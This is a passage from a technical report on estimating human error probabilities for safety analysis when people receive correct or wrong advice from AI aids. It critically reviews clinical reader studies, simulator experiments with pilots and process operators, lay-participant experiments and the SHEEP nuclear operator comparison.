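The algorithm struggled with some patients whom unaided participants assessed easily. On those patients, a misleading prediction led participants to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. This is the most useful finding for a safety analyst, because it shows that people do not always catch an aid's mistakes, even on cases they would find easy without it.

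However, these results don't give a value for a. A concern rating only becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold for acting. Suppose nurses call a doctor at a rating of 6 or above, and ten nurses would each rate a certain emergency at 7 without AI. A misleading prediction lowers their average to 5. If all ten now give a 5, none of them calls and the HEP is 1. If five still give a 7 and five give a 3, the average is also 5, but half of them call and the HEP is 0.5. Someone with the individual ratings could apply a threshold and count the errors, but the published percentages can't be converted to an HEP. They also combine missed emergencies with false alarms, which have very different consequences on a ward.

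Students, most of them undergraduates, made up 97% of the participants, although AI Frontiers presents the results as evidence about nurses and human experts. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but it included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how much a full career of looking at deteriorating patients would help.

### Pilots with false position data

One experiment with pilots suggests that experience helps somewhat. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) concerns false satellite-navigation signals, not AI advice, but the pilot's problem is similar because a normally reliable source is wrong and looks normal. Pilots flew three scenarios in a simulator, and researchers recorded a failure whenever the false signals misled the pilot. Novices often trusted the GPS despite visible inconsistencies. Experts were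 more cautious, and more of them used the radio when unsure.

Experience did not make any of the pilots immune. They all seem to have begun by blaming a radio or instrument fault, and the most common bias was to look for information that confirmed this first guess. The scoring method is close to what an analyst needs to estimate an HEP, since each pilot had three opportunities to fail. But the researchers also used a category called "danger", and the analyst would have to decide whether to count it as an error when a pilot got into danger without being fooled.

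The novices also reported lower confidence than the experts while relying more on the false data. An analyst therefore shouldn't substitute a confidence questionnaire for counting what people do.

### A control room where the AI was right

Process operators are closer to the control-room crews for whom analysts first compiled HEPs. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. Group 1 had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. Group 2 had alarms ranked by importance, Group 3 also had the procedures on screen, and Group 4 had all of this plus an AI support system.

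The AI system detected a fault early, explained the likely consequences and showed a shortened procedure that changed with the state of the plant. It could also suggest the exact value when the operator had to set a control by hand.

Everyone faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup while throttling a pump. In the hardest, a cooling control failed and set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating. The researchers measured speed, accuracy of control settings, alarms and consequences, and also scored each attempt as a success or a failure. An attempt at the hardest scenario counted as a failure if the reactor reached its highest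 temperature alarm.

The AI group reacted and recovered faster than Group 3 in the two easier scenarios. It also did better on "overall performance", but the researchers based that measure on recovery time in those scenarios. Error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario. Errors fell significantly from one group to the next only in the hardest scenario, when the researchers ranked the alarms by importance.

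*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI group with the group that had on-screen procedures, and treats the AI's suggested settings as optimal. It measures participants' mistakes by how far they departed from those settings, so a participant who had good reason to reject a suggestion would still have scored badly. The experiment has no planted errors and therefore provides no estimate of *a*.

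Abbas and colleagues found that incidents had nearly the same consequences in both groups. The AI group reported a lighter workload but, on the questionnaires, poorer awareness of the situation. The paper's abstract says that awareness improved, so this finding deserves little weight. Lower awareness could matter much more when the advice is wrong than when it is right, but the experiment could not test that.

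The experiment can estimate r, and r was not always small. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how people went wrong with a working aid. Several did not notice a suggestion at once, and some skipped crucial steps while following one. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Giving up on the AI in that situation might protect an operator from bad advice, but here it led people to disregard good advice.

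### From a published table to an HEP

In their 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues calculated each group's probability of success with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the recorded variables depend on one another. Subtracting each value from 1 gives the probability of failure.

| Group | Easy scenario | Medium scenario | Hard scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paper procedures, unranked alarms | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
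| 2: ranked alarms | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 3: procedures on screen | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 4: AI support | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The analyst needs counts to put an interval on one of these rates. The researchers analysed data from 21 people in the AI group. The failure rate in the medium scenario was 0.09, so about two people failed (0.09 × 21 = 1.9), and the human error probability (HEP) is 2/21, or 0.095. A common Bayesian method adds half a failure and half a success to the counts, giving 2.5 failures and 19.5 successes. The resulting beta distribution has a 90% interval from 0.03 to 0.24. The same method reproduces the NRC's interval for the Halden crews.

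The same steps for Group 3, also with 21 people, give about three failures, an HEP of 0.14 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.30. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and the apparent benefit of the AI is a difference of one failure.

Reconstructing counts from a model is risky. In the hard scenario, the chance of failure in the Bayesian network is 0.69 for the AI group and 0.64 for Group 3. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to the same experiment, which reverses the order, with 0.55 for the AI group and 0.57 for Group 3. An analyst should ask for the raw failure counts before using either model. In both models, the AI group's chance of failure is above one half, even though the researchers considered the advice correct. An analyst who set r near zero because the advice was good would have been badly wrong about these participants.

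### Applying laboratory rates at work

The simplest mistake is to apply an experiment's average error rate to the actual system. In the earlier example, a = 0.4 and r = 0.02 gave an overall error rate of 3.9% when 5% of the advice was wrong. The same two rates give 11.5% in an experiment where a quarter of the advice is wrong. An analyst should estimate a and r as separate rates from the experiment and get the frequency of wrong advice from tests of the actual system.

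The two rates may also be different outside the experiment. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment had one hour of training and then dealt with faults for an hour. One pressed the emergency shutdown when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An operator with a year's experience would make fewer slips like that, so the r from such an experiment is probably too high for experienced staff.

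These experiments could overestimate or underestimate a. Students may check predictions less carefully than they would at work, because no patient dies if they accept a bad one. Newcomers, such as the novice pilots, also lack the knowledge to dispute a system's advice. Both effects would make the measured a too high. However, the researchers in the emergency-medicine experiment told participants that the system could make mistakes, and those in the augmented-reality experiment stressed that the suggestions might be wrong. Such warnings put people on guard, as does an aid that fails in one of every four cases, and this would make the measured a too low.

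Underestimating a is more dangerous in a safety case than overestimating it, because the analyst then credits the human check with protection it doesn't provide. Experimenters who want a figure that analysts can safely use should therefore first address the warnings and the frequent failures. They could let people work with the aid until it is familiar, give no special reminder that it may be wrong, and plant a single error late in a long run of good advice. Each participant would then have only one opportunity to catch an error, but the conditions would resemble those in which the check has to work.

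## What do clinical reader studies contribute?

Clinical reader studies test people who do the job or are training for it, usually on cases from real patients, whereas most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or novices. Hospital archives hold many scans whose diagnosis is now known, so researchers can show the same scan to many clinicians, with and without AI, and score every answer.

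### Many readers, many cases

In a multi-reader, multi-case study, every clinician reads every case twice, once with the AI and once without. A washout period of several weeks between the readings gives them time to forget what they saw. In a small study of this kind, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans from 20 patients. The scans were split into two sets. Each radiologist read one set with AI help and the other without it, then swapped the sets at least four weeks later. That gave 9 × 20 × 2 = 360 readings.

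The purpose is to learn about other radiologists and other patients, so the standard analysis treats both the readers and the cases as random samples. In its simplest form, the variance of an average error rate is

V(readers)/R + V(cases)/C + V(rest)/(R × C)

Here R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. V(readers) is how much error rates vary between readers, and V(cases) is how much they vary between cases. V(rest) covers all other variation, such as one reader's trouble with a particular scan.

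Recruiting more readers does not reduce V(cases)/C. This matters for the error rate under wrong advice, a, because only cases with wrong advice count towards it. If a study has five such cases, and error rates vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cases alone contribute a standard error of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. That gives a 95% margin of about 18 percentage points either way, however many readers take part.

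Researchers don't always analyse the design this way. Kim, Schramm and colleagues based their sample size on the number of readings and tested the pooled readings as if they were independent, so the differences they report are probably less certain than they look.

### What the usual results hide

Reader studies often report the area under the curve (AUC). Readers rate how suspicious each case looks, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing two scanners, but it doesn't provide an error rate because it isn't tied to a threshold for acting.

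Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers call diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call healthy. Both reflect readers' errors, but they average over cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose unaided readers find 80 of 100 cancers. An AI flags 90 of the 100, and with its help readers find 87 of the flagged cancers but only 3 of the 10 unflagged ones. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, but readers miss 70% of the cancers that the AI misses.

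Large trials have the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, which randomised more than 100,000 women in the Swedish breast-screening programme to screening with or without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures are strong evidence that the AI helped on average, but they don't show how many of the missed cancers the AI had also missed.

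To recover the two rates, an analyst needs the results split by whether the AI was right. Readers' errors under wrong advice are omissions when the AI missed a diseased case and commissions when it flagged a healthy one. All other errors count towards r, the error rate under correct advice.

In the aneurysm study, this split reveals an effect that does not show up in specificity, which was 0.79 both with and without the AI. Ten of the scans contained a false alarm, where the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. Unaided, the three least experienced readers recommended a follow-up examination for 10 of 30 such findings (three readers, ten findings each), a baseline error rate of 0.33. With the AI's mark on the scan, they did so for 22 of 30, an error rate of 0.73. The three most experienced readers went from 11 of 30 to 9 of 30.

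Some of those follow-ups may not have come from misplaced trust in the AI. Two of the radiologists told Kim, Schramm and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An analyst should still count such a follow-up as an error, because the patient has the needless examination either way.

In an eye-tracking study included in Sánchez's review, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, so the error rate when the AI gave no alert was about 0.61, against a baseline of 0.29. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, reports that readers' eyes also settled on these cancers less often and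 for less time when they used the AI. Readers may therefore have missed some of the cancers because they never looked at them properly, rather than because they misjudged what they saw.

### The Dratsch experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a widely cited measurement of this bias among clinicians. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A BI-RADS category largely determines what happens to the patient next, though it is not a diagnosis. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

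The researchers simulated the advice by choosing the suggestions and presenting them as the output of an AI. The interface could also display a heatmap over the image.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. In this report's terms, r was about 0.2 in every group, while a fell with experience, from 0.80 to 0.75 to 0.55.

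The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. They were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the group had only five readers. The spread between readers that Dratsch and colleagues report gives a 90% interval of about 0.46 to 0.63 for the group's *a*, and the interval would be wider if it allowed for the small number of mammograms.

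Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided baseline. The readers got about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions wrong, and would presumably have misread some of the 12 with incorrect suggestions unaided. The scoring is also strict, because picking the neighbouring category counts as an error even if it would hardly change the patient's care.

Sánchez accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't accept it as an estimate of the size of the effect in routine screening, partly because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. That is a fair reason not to copy the figures, but it doesn't mean they are too high, because frequent failures make people more wary. The lack of real patients is more likely to have inflated them.

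### Newer studies with different results

Clinical experiments published in 2025 and 2026 give lower values of a, and some of them include the baseline that the mammography experiment lacks.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The AI was wrong on five lesions. The results support the researchers' conclusion that the dermatologists relied little on the AI. When its advice was wrong, they kept 487 of the 569 answers they had initially gotten right.

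In the paper's table of answers before and after the advice, 625 (56%) of the 1,115 decisions with wrong advice ended in error. Most of those errors had nothing to do with the AI, since 546 answers (49%) were already wrong before the dermatologists saw its advice. With correct advice, the error rate fell from 33% to 30%. The scoring raised all these rates, because an answer near the middle of the sliding scale counted as wrong whatever the lesion was.

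The researchers picked the five lesions for the AI's "mistakes" at random, but by chance these were harder than the rest. The dermatologists' unaided error rate was 49% on those five and 33% on the others. Having 223 readers could not correct for this, because the problem was again too few cases.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real AI with real mistakes. It had done well on laboratory images but was wrong on 9 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, each of whom received three examinations. They answered unaided, then saw a heatmap of where the AI was "looking", then its diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, students' error rate went from 45% before any AI feedback to 51% after it, and qualified radiographers' from 39% to 44%. These shifts are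 rough because the "before" figures count individual images and the "after" figures count whole examinations. The final rate for qualified radiographers also comes from only 39 decisions. (The paper's own averages weight each examination equally and put that rate at 36%.)

In other experiments, participants received the advice together with the case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of the findings in 15 invented breast cases, without seeing any images. Each case had one version with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and another with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one of the two. This is a strong design because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out when comparing the effects of right and wrong advice.

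Wrong advice affected what residents proposed to do more than how they rated the findings. Errors in management, such as choosing routine screening over a biopsy, rose from 16% to 33%. Errors in the BI-RADS category rose from 27% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Scoring only the ratings would have missed part of the harm, and it is the management decision that directly affects the patient. Early-stage residents accounted for nearly all of the rise. On malignant cases, they chose the right management 92% of the time with correct advice and 48% with wrong advice.

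Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel and did not independently check their credentials. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. Together, they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The rejections include cases where participants did not record an answer in time. Leaving those out changes the two error rates slightly, to 52% and 13%.

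That 50% is probably too low an estimate of a. Participants only had to reject a wrong recommendation to be scored as right, whereas on a ward somebody must then find the correct one. They also learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. Clinicians seldom get such feedback in practice. Participants rated their trust lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, but still accepted the wrong ones half the time.

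The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group whose recommendations had no inserted errors.

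The 76.1% covers both flawed and sound cases, so it does not give a directly. If the group erred on 9.5% of its three sound cases, the same rate as the physicians with clean advice, then its overall error rate of 23.9% implies that it erred on about 38% of the flawed cases (the average of 9.5 and 38.3 is 23.9). Using the trial's statistically adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 points, raises that estimate to 46%.

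Consulting the AI was optional, and *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants did so. If the others erred at the same rate as the group given error-free advice, those who consulted the AI erred on roughly half of the cases where its advice was wrong. The 38% figure suits a workplace where people may ignore the AI, and the estimate of roughly half suits one where they cannot avoid seeing its advice.

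| Study and group | Participants | Wrong advice | When advice appeared | Error rate, correct advice (r) | Error rate, wrong advice (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 11 | 30% | With the case | 20% | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 11 | 30% | With the case | 19% | 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 5 | 30% | With the case | 18% | 55% |
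| Küper and colleagues: dermatologists | 223 | 21% | After own answer | 30% | 56% |
| Rainey and colleagues: student radiographers | 54 | 43% | After own answer | 42% | 51% |
| Rainey and colleagues: qualified radiographers | 40 | 43% | After own answer | 30% | 44% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents, management | 10 | 50% | With the case | 23% | 55% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents, management | 10 | 50% | With the case | 9% | 11% |
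| Choudhury and colleagues: nurses and physicians | 68 | 52% | With the case | 16% | 50% |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 | 50% in one group, none in the other | On request | 10% | About 38% (estimated) |

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the task. The dermatologists' a is about the same as that of the very experienced mammogram readers, but the dermatologists would have made most of those errors anyway, and their rise over the baseline was only 7 percentage points. An analyst who wants to credit the person with catching the AI's errors still needs the full 56%, because the patient gets the wrong answer whether the error started with the AI or the dermatologist.

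Wrong advice also varies in how easily a clinician can refute it. The advanced residents had written findings, and the misleading risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. A mammogram reader first has to extract the findings from the image, and a wrong suggestion can affect that step too.

Experience helped in most of these studies, but by varying amounts. Among the residents, *a* fell from 55% in the early group to 11% in the advanced group, though each level had only ten people. In the mammography experiment, it fell only to 55% even with more than 15 years in the job. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in a study of 21 clinicians. When the AI advice was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. Those percentages appear to rest on four and six decisions respectively,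 so they can't support much. They are consistent with the aneurysm study, however, in suggesting that beginners are the main concern, and a hospital that lets its juniors work alone with an AI at night should use the juniors' error rate.

The order in which people see the case and the advice probably matters as well. The dermatologists and radiographers had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and wrong advice moved their error rates by only 4 to 7 points. Early-stage residents, who saw the case and the advice together, erred 32 points more often with wrong advice than with correct advice. These figures are not directly comparable, and none of the studies varied only the order, so the size of the effect is unknown. Answering first does not protect people completely. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents re-rated mammograms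 after seeing an AI's output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

The source of the advice may matter less than any of this. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If this result holds up, older studies of doctors who received bad advice from colleagues could help fill gaps in the data on AI.

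### Enriched, archived and stripped of context

All of these studies contain far more wrong advice than a working system should produce, and many contain far more disease than a clinic would see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases, whereas screening in the MASAI trial found about five or six cancers per thousand women.

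Researchers enrich their case sets because reading enough ordinary cases would take too long. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of the cancers. One reader would have to read 12/(0.006 × 0.1) = 20,000 mammograms from an ordinary screening queue to see 12 cancers that the AI missed. At a minute each, that would take more than 300 hours, and the study needs many readers.

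Enrichment is also easier to defend for a and r than for most other results. Both are conditional rates, so adding cases with wrong advice does not in itself distort them, as long as readers treat each case as they would at work. That is doubtful, partly because readers may search less hard when disease is rare.

Analysts can easily forget to correct for the mix of wrong advice in a reader study. Suppose a study contains 10 cancers that the AI missed and 10 false alarms, and readers err on 6 of the missed cancers and 2 of the false alarms. The pooled a is 40%. Now take 10,000 women in ordinary screening, 60 of whom have cancer. Suppose the AI misses 6 of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women, or 497. Readers would make about 3.6 errors on the missed cancers and 99 on the false alarms, or 103 errors in 503 cases of wrong advice, so a is about 20%. The study's rate for each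 type of error was right, but its even split between the two types would not occur in a clinic, so an analyst should carry the two rates over separately.

Researchers prefer archived cases with a settled diagnosis because they need a reference standard to score against. This tends to exclude the ambiguous patients whom a clinician and an AI might both misdiagnose.

The readers also get less information than they would at work. In the aneurysm study, they learned the patient's age only if they asked. Many of the radiographers and students looked at X-rays on their phones, which Rainey and colleagues give as one reason for the low overall accuracy. A clinician who can check earlier scans and the patient's history, or call the referring doctor, has more grounds for rejecting a bad recommendation, so a study that doesn't provide these may overestimate a.

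Working conditions can have the opposite effect. The aneurysm readers took 136 seconds per scan with the AI and 179 seconds without it. They could take as long as they liked in the study, but if a hospital fills the saved time with more scans, its radiologists have less time to notice when the AI is wrong.

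## Do results from lay participants carry over to professionals?

Most experiments on AI advice use lay people rather than clinicians or operators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers 22 studies of how people rely on AI, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews studies that show people which parts of an image influenced an AI's output. At least 62% of those studies used lay people, and 9% used experts in the subject. If error rates from lay participants applied to professionals, safety analysts would have far more data to work with.

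Researchers often use lay participants, partly because they are cheap to recruit. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), about 200 people each earned £1.29 for a 14-minute task, or roughly £260 in total. Hiring 200 reactor operators would cost far more. Large samples also let researchers give different groups different instructions and still detect a difference. Experiments with lay people are also easier to control. Vicente and Matute invented the disease, the tissue samples and the AI in their experiments, partly so that no participant could bring prior knowledge to the task. Professionals, however, rely on prior knowledge in their work.

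The experiments tend to be short. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Most reported average performance across all cases, combining those where the AI's advice was right with those where it was wrong. A study's subject matter can also mislead readers about who took part. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) notes that most studies chose tasks from fields such as medicine, justice and finance, but seldom recruited experts. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) criticizes this research for largely overlooking realistic decisions.

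### Dark and light cells

Vicente and Matute's work is a good example of what experiments with lay participants can do, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and published the error rates for each type of case. In their first experiment, 175 university students (average age 18.5) played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, in proportions from 80/20 to 20/80, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. Some students learned that mostly dark meant "positive", and others learned the reverse. Everyone practised on at least 12 samples first.

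The students then classified 60 samples, each with a label that they believed came from an AI. The label was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50. None of the mislabeled samples appeared among the first ten, so that students would not lose trust in the AI early. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

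When the label was wrong, the "20% wrong" group erred on 13% of samples, the "80% correct" group on 20% and the uninformed group on 29%. These rates are direct estimates of a, the error rate under wrong advice. When the label was right, all three groups erred on only 1 to 2% of samples, so the warning did not noticeably lead people to reject good advice.

The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that one wording works better. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the ten wrong labels, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. After the researchers switched the AI off, students still misclassified 7%, 13% and 19% of similar samples, so some of them seem to have learned the AI's mistake.

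Two further experiments recruited adults online and replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the first, warned participants erred on about 17% of the samples with wrong labels, and unwarned participants on about 30%. In the second, the rates were 32% for warned participants and 35% for unwarned ones. Another group in the second experiment received the warning but worked without the AI, and erred on 4% of the same samples.

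Wrong advice multiplied the error rate of warned participants by 8 (0.32/0.04), in a task they could do almost perfectly alone. The effect of warnings is much less certain. The ratio of the warned group's error rate to the uninformed group's was 0.45 in the first experiment, using the "20% wrong" group, and 0.58 and 0.91 in the next two. Chance could explain the gap between the last two ratios, but an analyst who had seen only the earlier results would have concluded that a warning cuts errors by about half. It makes sense to check that a ratio holds for another 200 lay people before asking whether it holds for professionals.

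Error rates also varied widely between individuals. In the uninformed student group, the mean was 29% and the standard deviation was 37 percentage points. If every student had the same 29% chance of following each wrong label, the standard deviation would have been about 14 points. Some students must have followed the AI nearly every time and others hardly ever.

### What the meta-analyses found

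*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, some with doctors and others with crowd workers or students. It found no significant difference between types of participant in how much AI help improved performance.

The same researchers got a different answer from a much larger set of results. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that crowd workers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did.

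Neither result is strong evidence about professionals. In the 2026 analysis, "other participants" means everyone who isn't a crowd worker, including students. Crowd workers and professionals also tend to do different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat their comparisons as exploratory because such differences overlap.

Another problem is that both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation between people. If AI help reduces errors by 5 percentage points, g is 0.5 in a group whose error rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 1.0 in a group where it is 5 points. A uniform group of trained professionals can therefore seem to gain more than a mixed online crowd when both avoid the same number of errors. Hedges' g also averages over cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. The 2026 analysis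 excludes experiments with a simulated AI, such as the cell experiments, although these are the best suited to measuring a.

Reviews within medicine compare people who at least work in the same field. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. These results again measure overall gains. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* examines wrong advice separately. Medical students and physicians diagnosed ear infections with a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. Students were the most likely to accept its wrong advice, and the least experienced physicians were the next most likely. This agrees with the effect of experience among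 radiologists.

### Thirty-six operators and thirty-six students

The best direct test in safety engineering is the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) at Idaho National Laboratory. It compared 36 licensed operators from Korean nuclear plants with 36 nuclear engineering students. Both groups used Rancor, the simplified reactor simulator described earlier, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which has more complicated systems and procedures. Each participant worked alone. Park and colleagues compared the results with HuREX data from licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The table gives errors over opportunities, with omissions and wrong actions combined.

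| Task | Rancor: students | Rancor: operators | CNS: students | CNS: operators | Full-scope: operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a reading with a limit | 0/1,056 | 0/1,082 | 0/1,216 | 0/1,257 | 1/6,930 |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 6/1,370 (0.4%) | 0/1,417 | 22/1,754 (1.3%) | 10/1,786 (0.6%) | 19/9,572 (0.2%) |
| Working a simple on/off control | 2/1,342 (0.1%) | 2/1,323 (0.2%) | 9/963 (0.9%) | 8/1,041 (0.8%) | 37/2,762 (1.3%) |
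| Controlling a changing process by hand | 22/44 (50%) | 15/43 (35%) | 5/118 (4%) | 1/128 (0.8%) | 29/556 (5%) |
| Identifying the overall state of the plant | – | – | 9/30 (30%) | 0/30 | 1/197 (0.5%) |

The type of participant makes little difference on routine checks. Nobody in SHEEP made an error in more than 4,600 comparisons of a reading with a limit, and crews in full-scope simulators almost never did.

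Identifying the state of the plant is the task in the table most like judging an AI's diagnosis. Students got it wrong 9 times in 30, while operators made no errors. The 90% Bayesian intervals run from 18% to 45% for students and up to 6% for operators, which suggests that students were at least three times as likely to err. The ratio could be far larger, because operators made no errors at all. Applying the students' 30% error rate to full-scope crews would overestimate the crews' rate by a factor of about 60.

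When people controlled a changing process by hand, error rates depended more on the simulator than on whether the participants were students or operators. In Rancor, students had an error rate of 50% and operators 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the operators' rate was about seven times that of licensed crews in full-scope simulators, while operators on the CNS had about a seventh of those crews' rate. An absolute error rate measured on the wrong equipment therefore does not transfer, even when the participants are professionals.

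Over all tasks, students erred about 1.5 times as often as operators in Rancor and 3.2 times as often in the CNS. Expertise may matter more on a more complicated system. If so, results from a simple online task would understate the advantage of professionals.

Operators also corrected a larger share of their own errors than students did. In Rancor, operators corrected 12 of 52 errors and students corrected 6 of 68. In the CNS, operators corrected 3 of 27 and students corrected none of 82. Park and colleagues suspect that the three CNS corrections were due more to procedures that repeat the same checks than to the operators' skill.

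SHEEP is a limited test of lay data because its students had taken courses in subjects such as reactor theory, which made them much closer to the operators than crowd workers would be. It also involved no AI advice. One Rancor scenario paired a ruptured steam-generator tube with a failed indicator, but the published totals combine all scenarios. Separate counts for that scenario would show whether students and operators cope differently with a faulty instrument.

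### Rates, ratios and directions

An analyst can apply a lay experiment's absolute error rate to professionals, or only the ratio between error rates with and without wrong advice, or only the direction of the effect. Using the absolute rate assumes that if students follow 29% of wrong advice, operators will too. Using the ratio assumes only that wrong advice multiplies errors by the same factor in both groups, even if their baseline error rates differ. Using the direction assumes only that wrong advice makes both groups worse.

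The ratio between error rates in two conditions carries over from lay people to professionals if being a professional changes both rates by the same factor. If lay people err 10% of the time unaided and 40% with wrong advice, and professionals err half as often in each case, their rates are 5% and 20% and the ratio is still 4. SHEEP allows one test of this assumption, using the earlier comparison of automated and manual tasks in Rancor. The ratio there was 4.1 for students but 1.7 for operators, and the operators' result was not statistically significant. The direction of the effect may have carried over, but there is little reason to trust the ratio.

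Domain knowledge should lower the error rate in both conditions, but probably by more when the advice is wrong, because it gives the person grounds to reject the advice. That would make the professionals' ratio smaller but would not necessarily remove the effect. The participants in the cell experiments knew everything they needed to classify the samples, and wrong labels still misled them.

Higher stakes give people a reason to check more carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that crowd workers' incentives are mostly money. The people in the cell experiments earned the equivalent of about £5.50 to £6 an hour, and no patient depended on their answers. Stakes also differ between kinds of error. Vicente and Matute found no reliable difference between wrong advice that would cause a false alarm and wrong advice that would cause a missed disease. They suggest that their non-experts may have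 weighed the two errors equally, whereas physicians typically do not. An analyst therefore should not apply the ratio of omission to commission errors found in lay participants to professionals.

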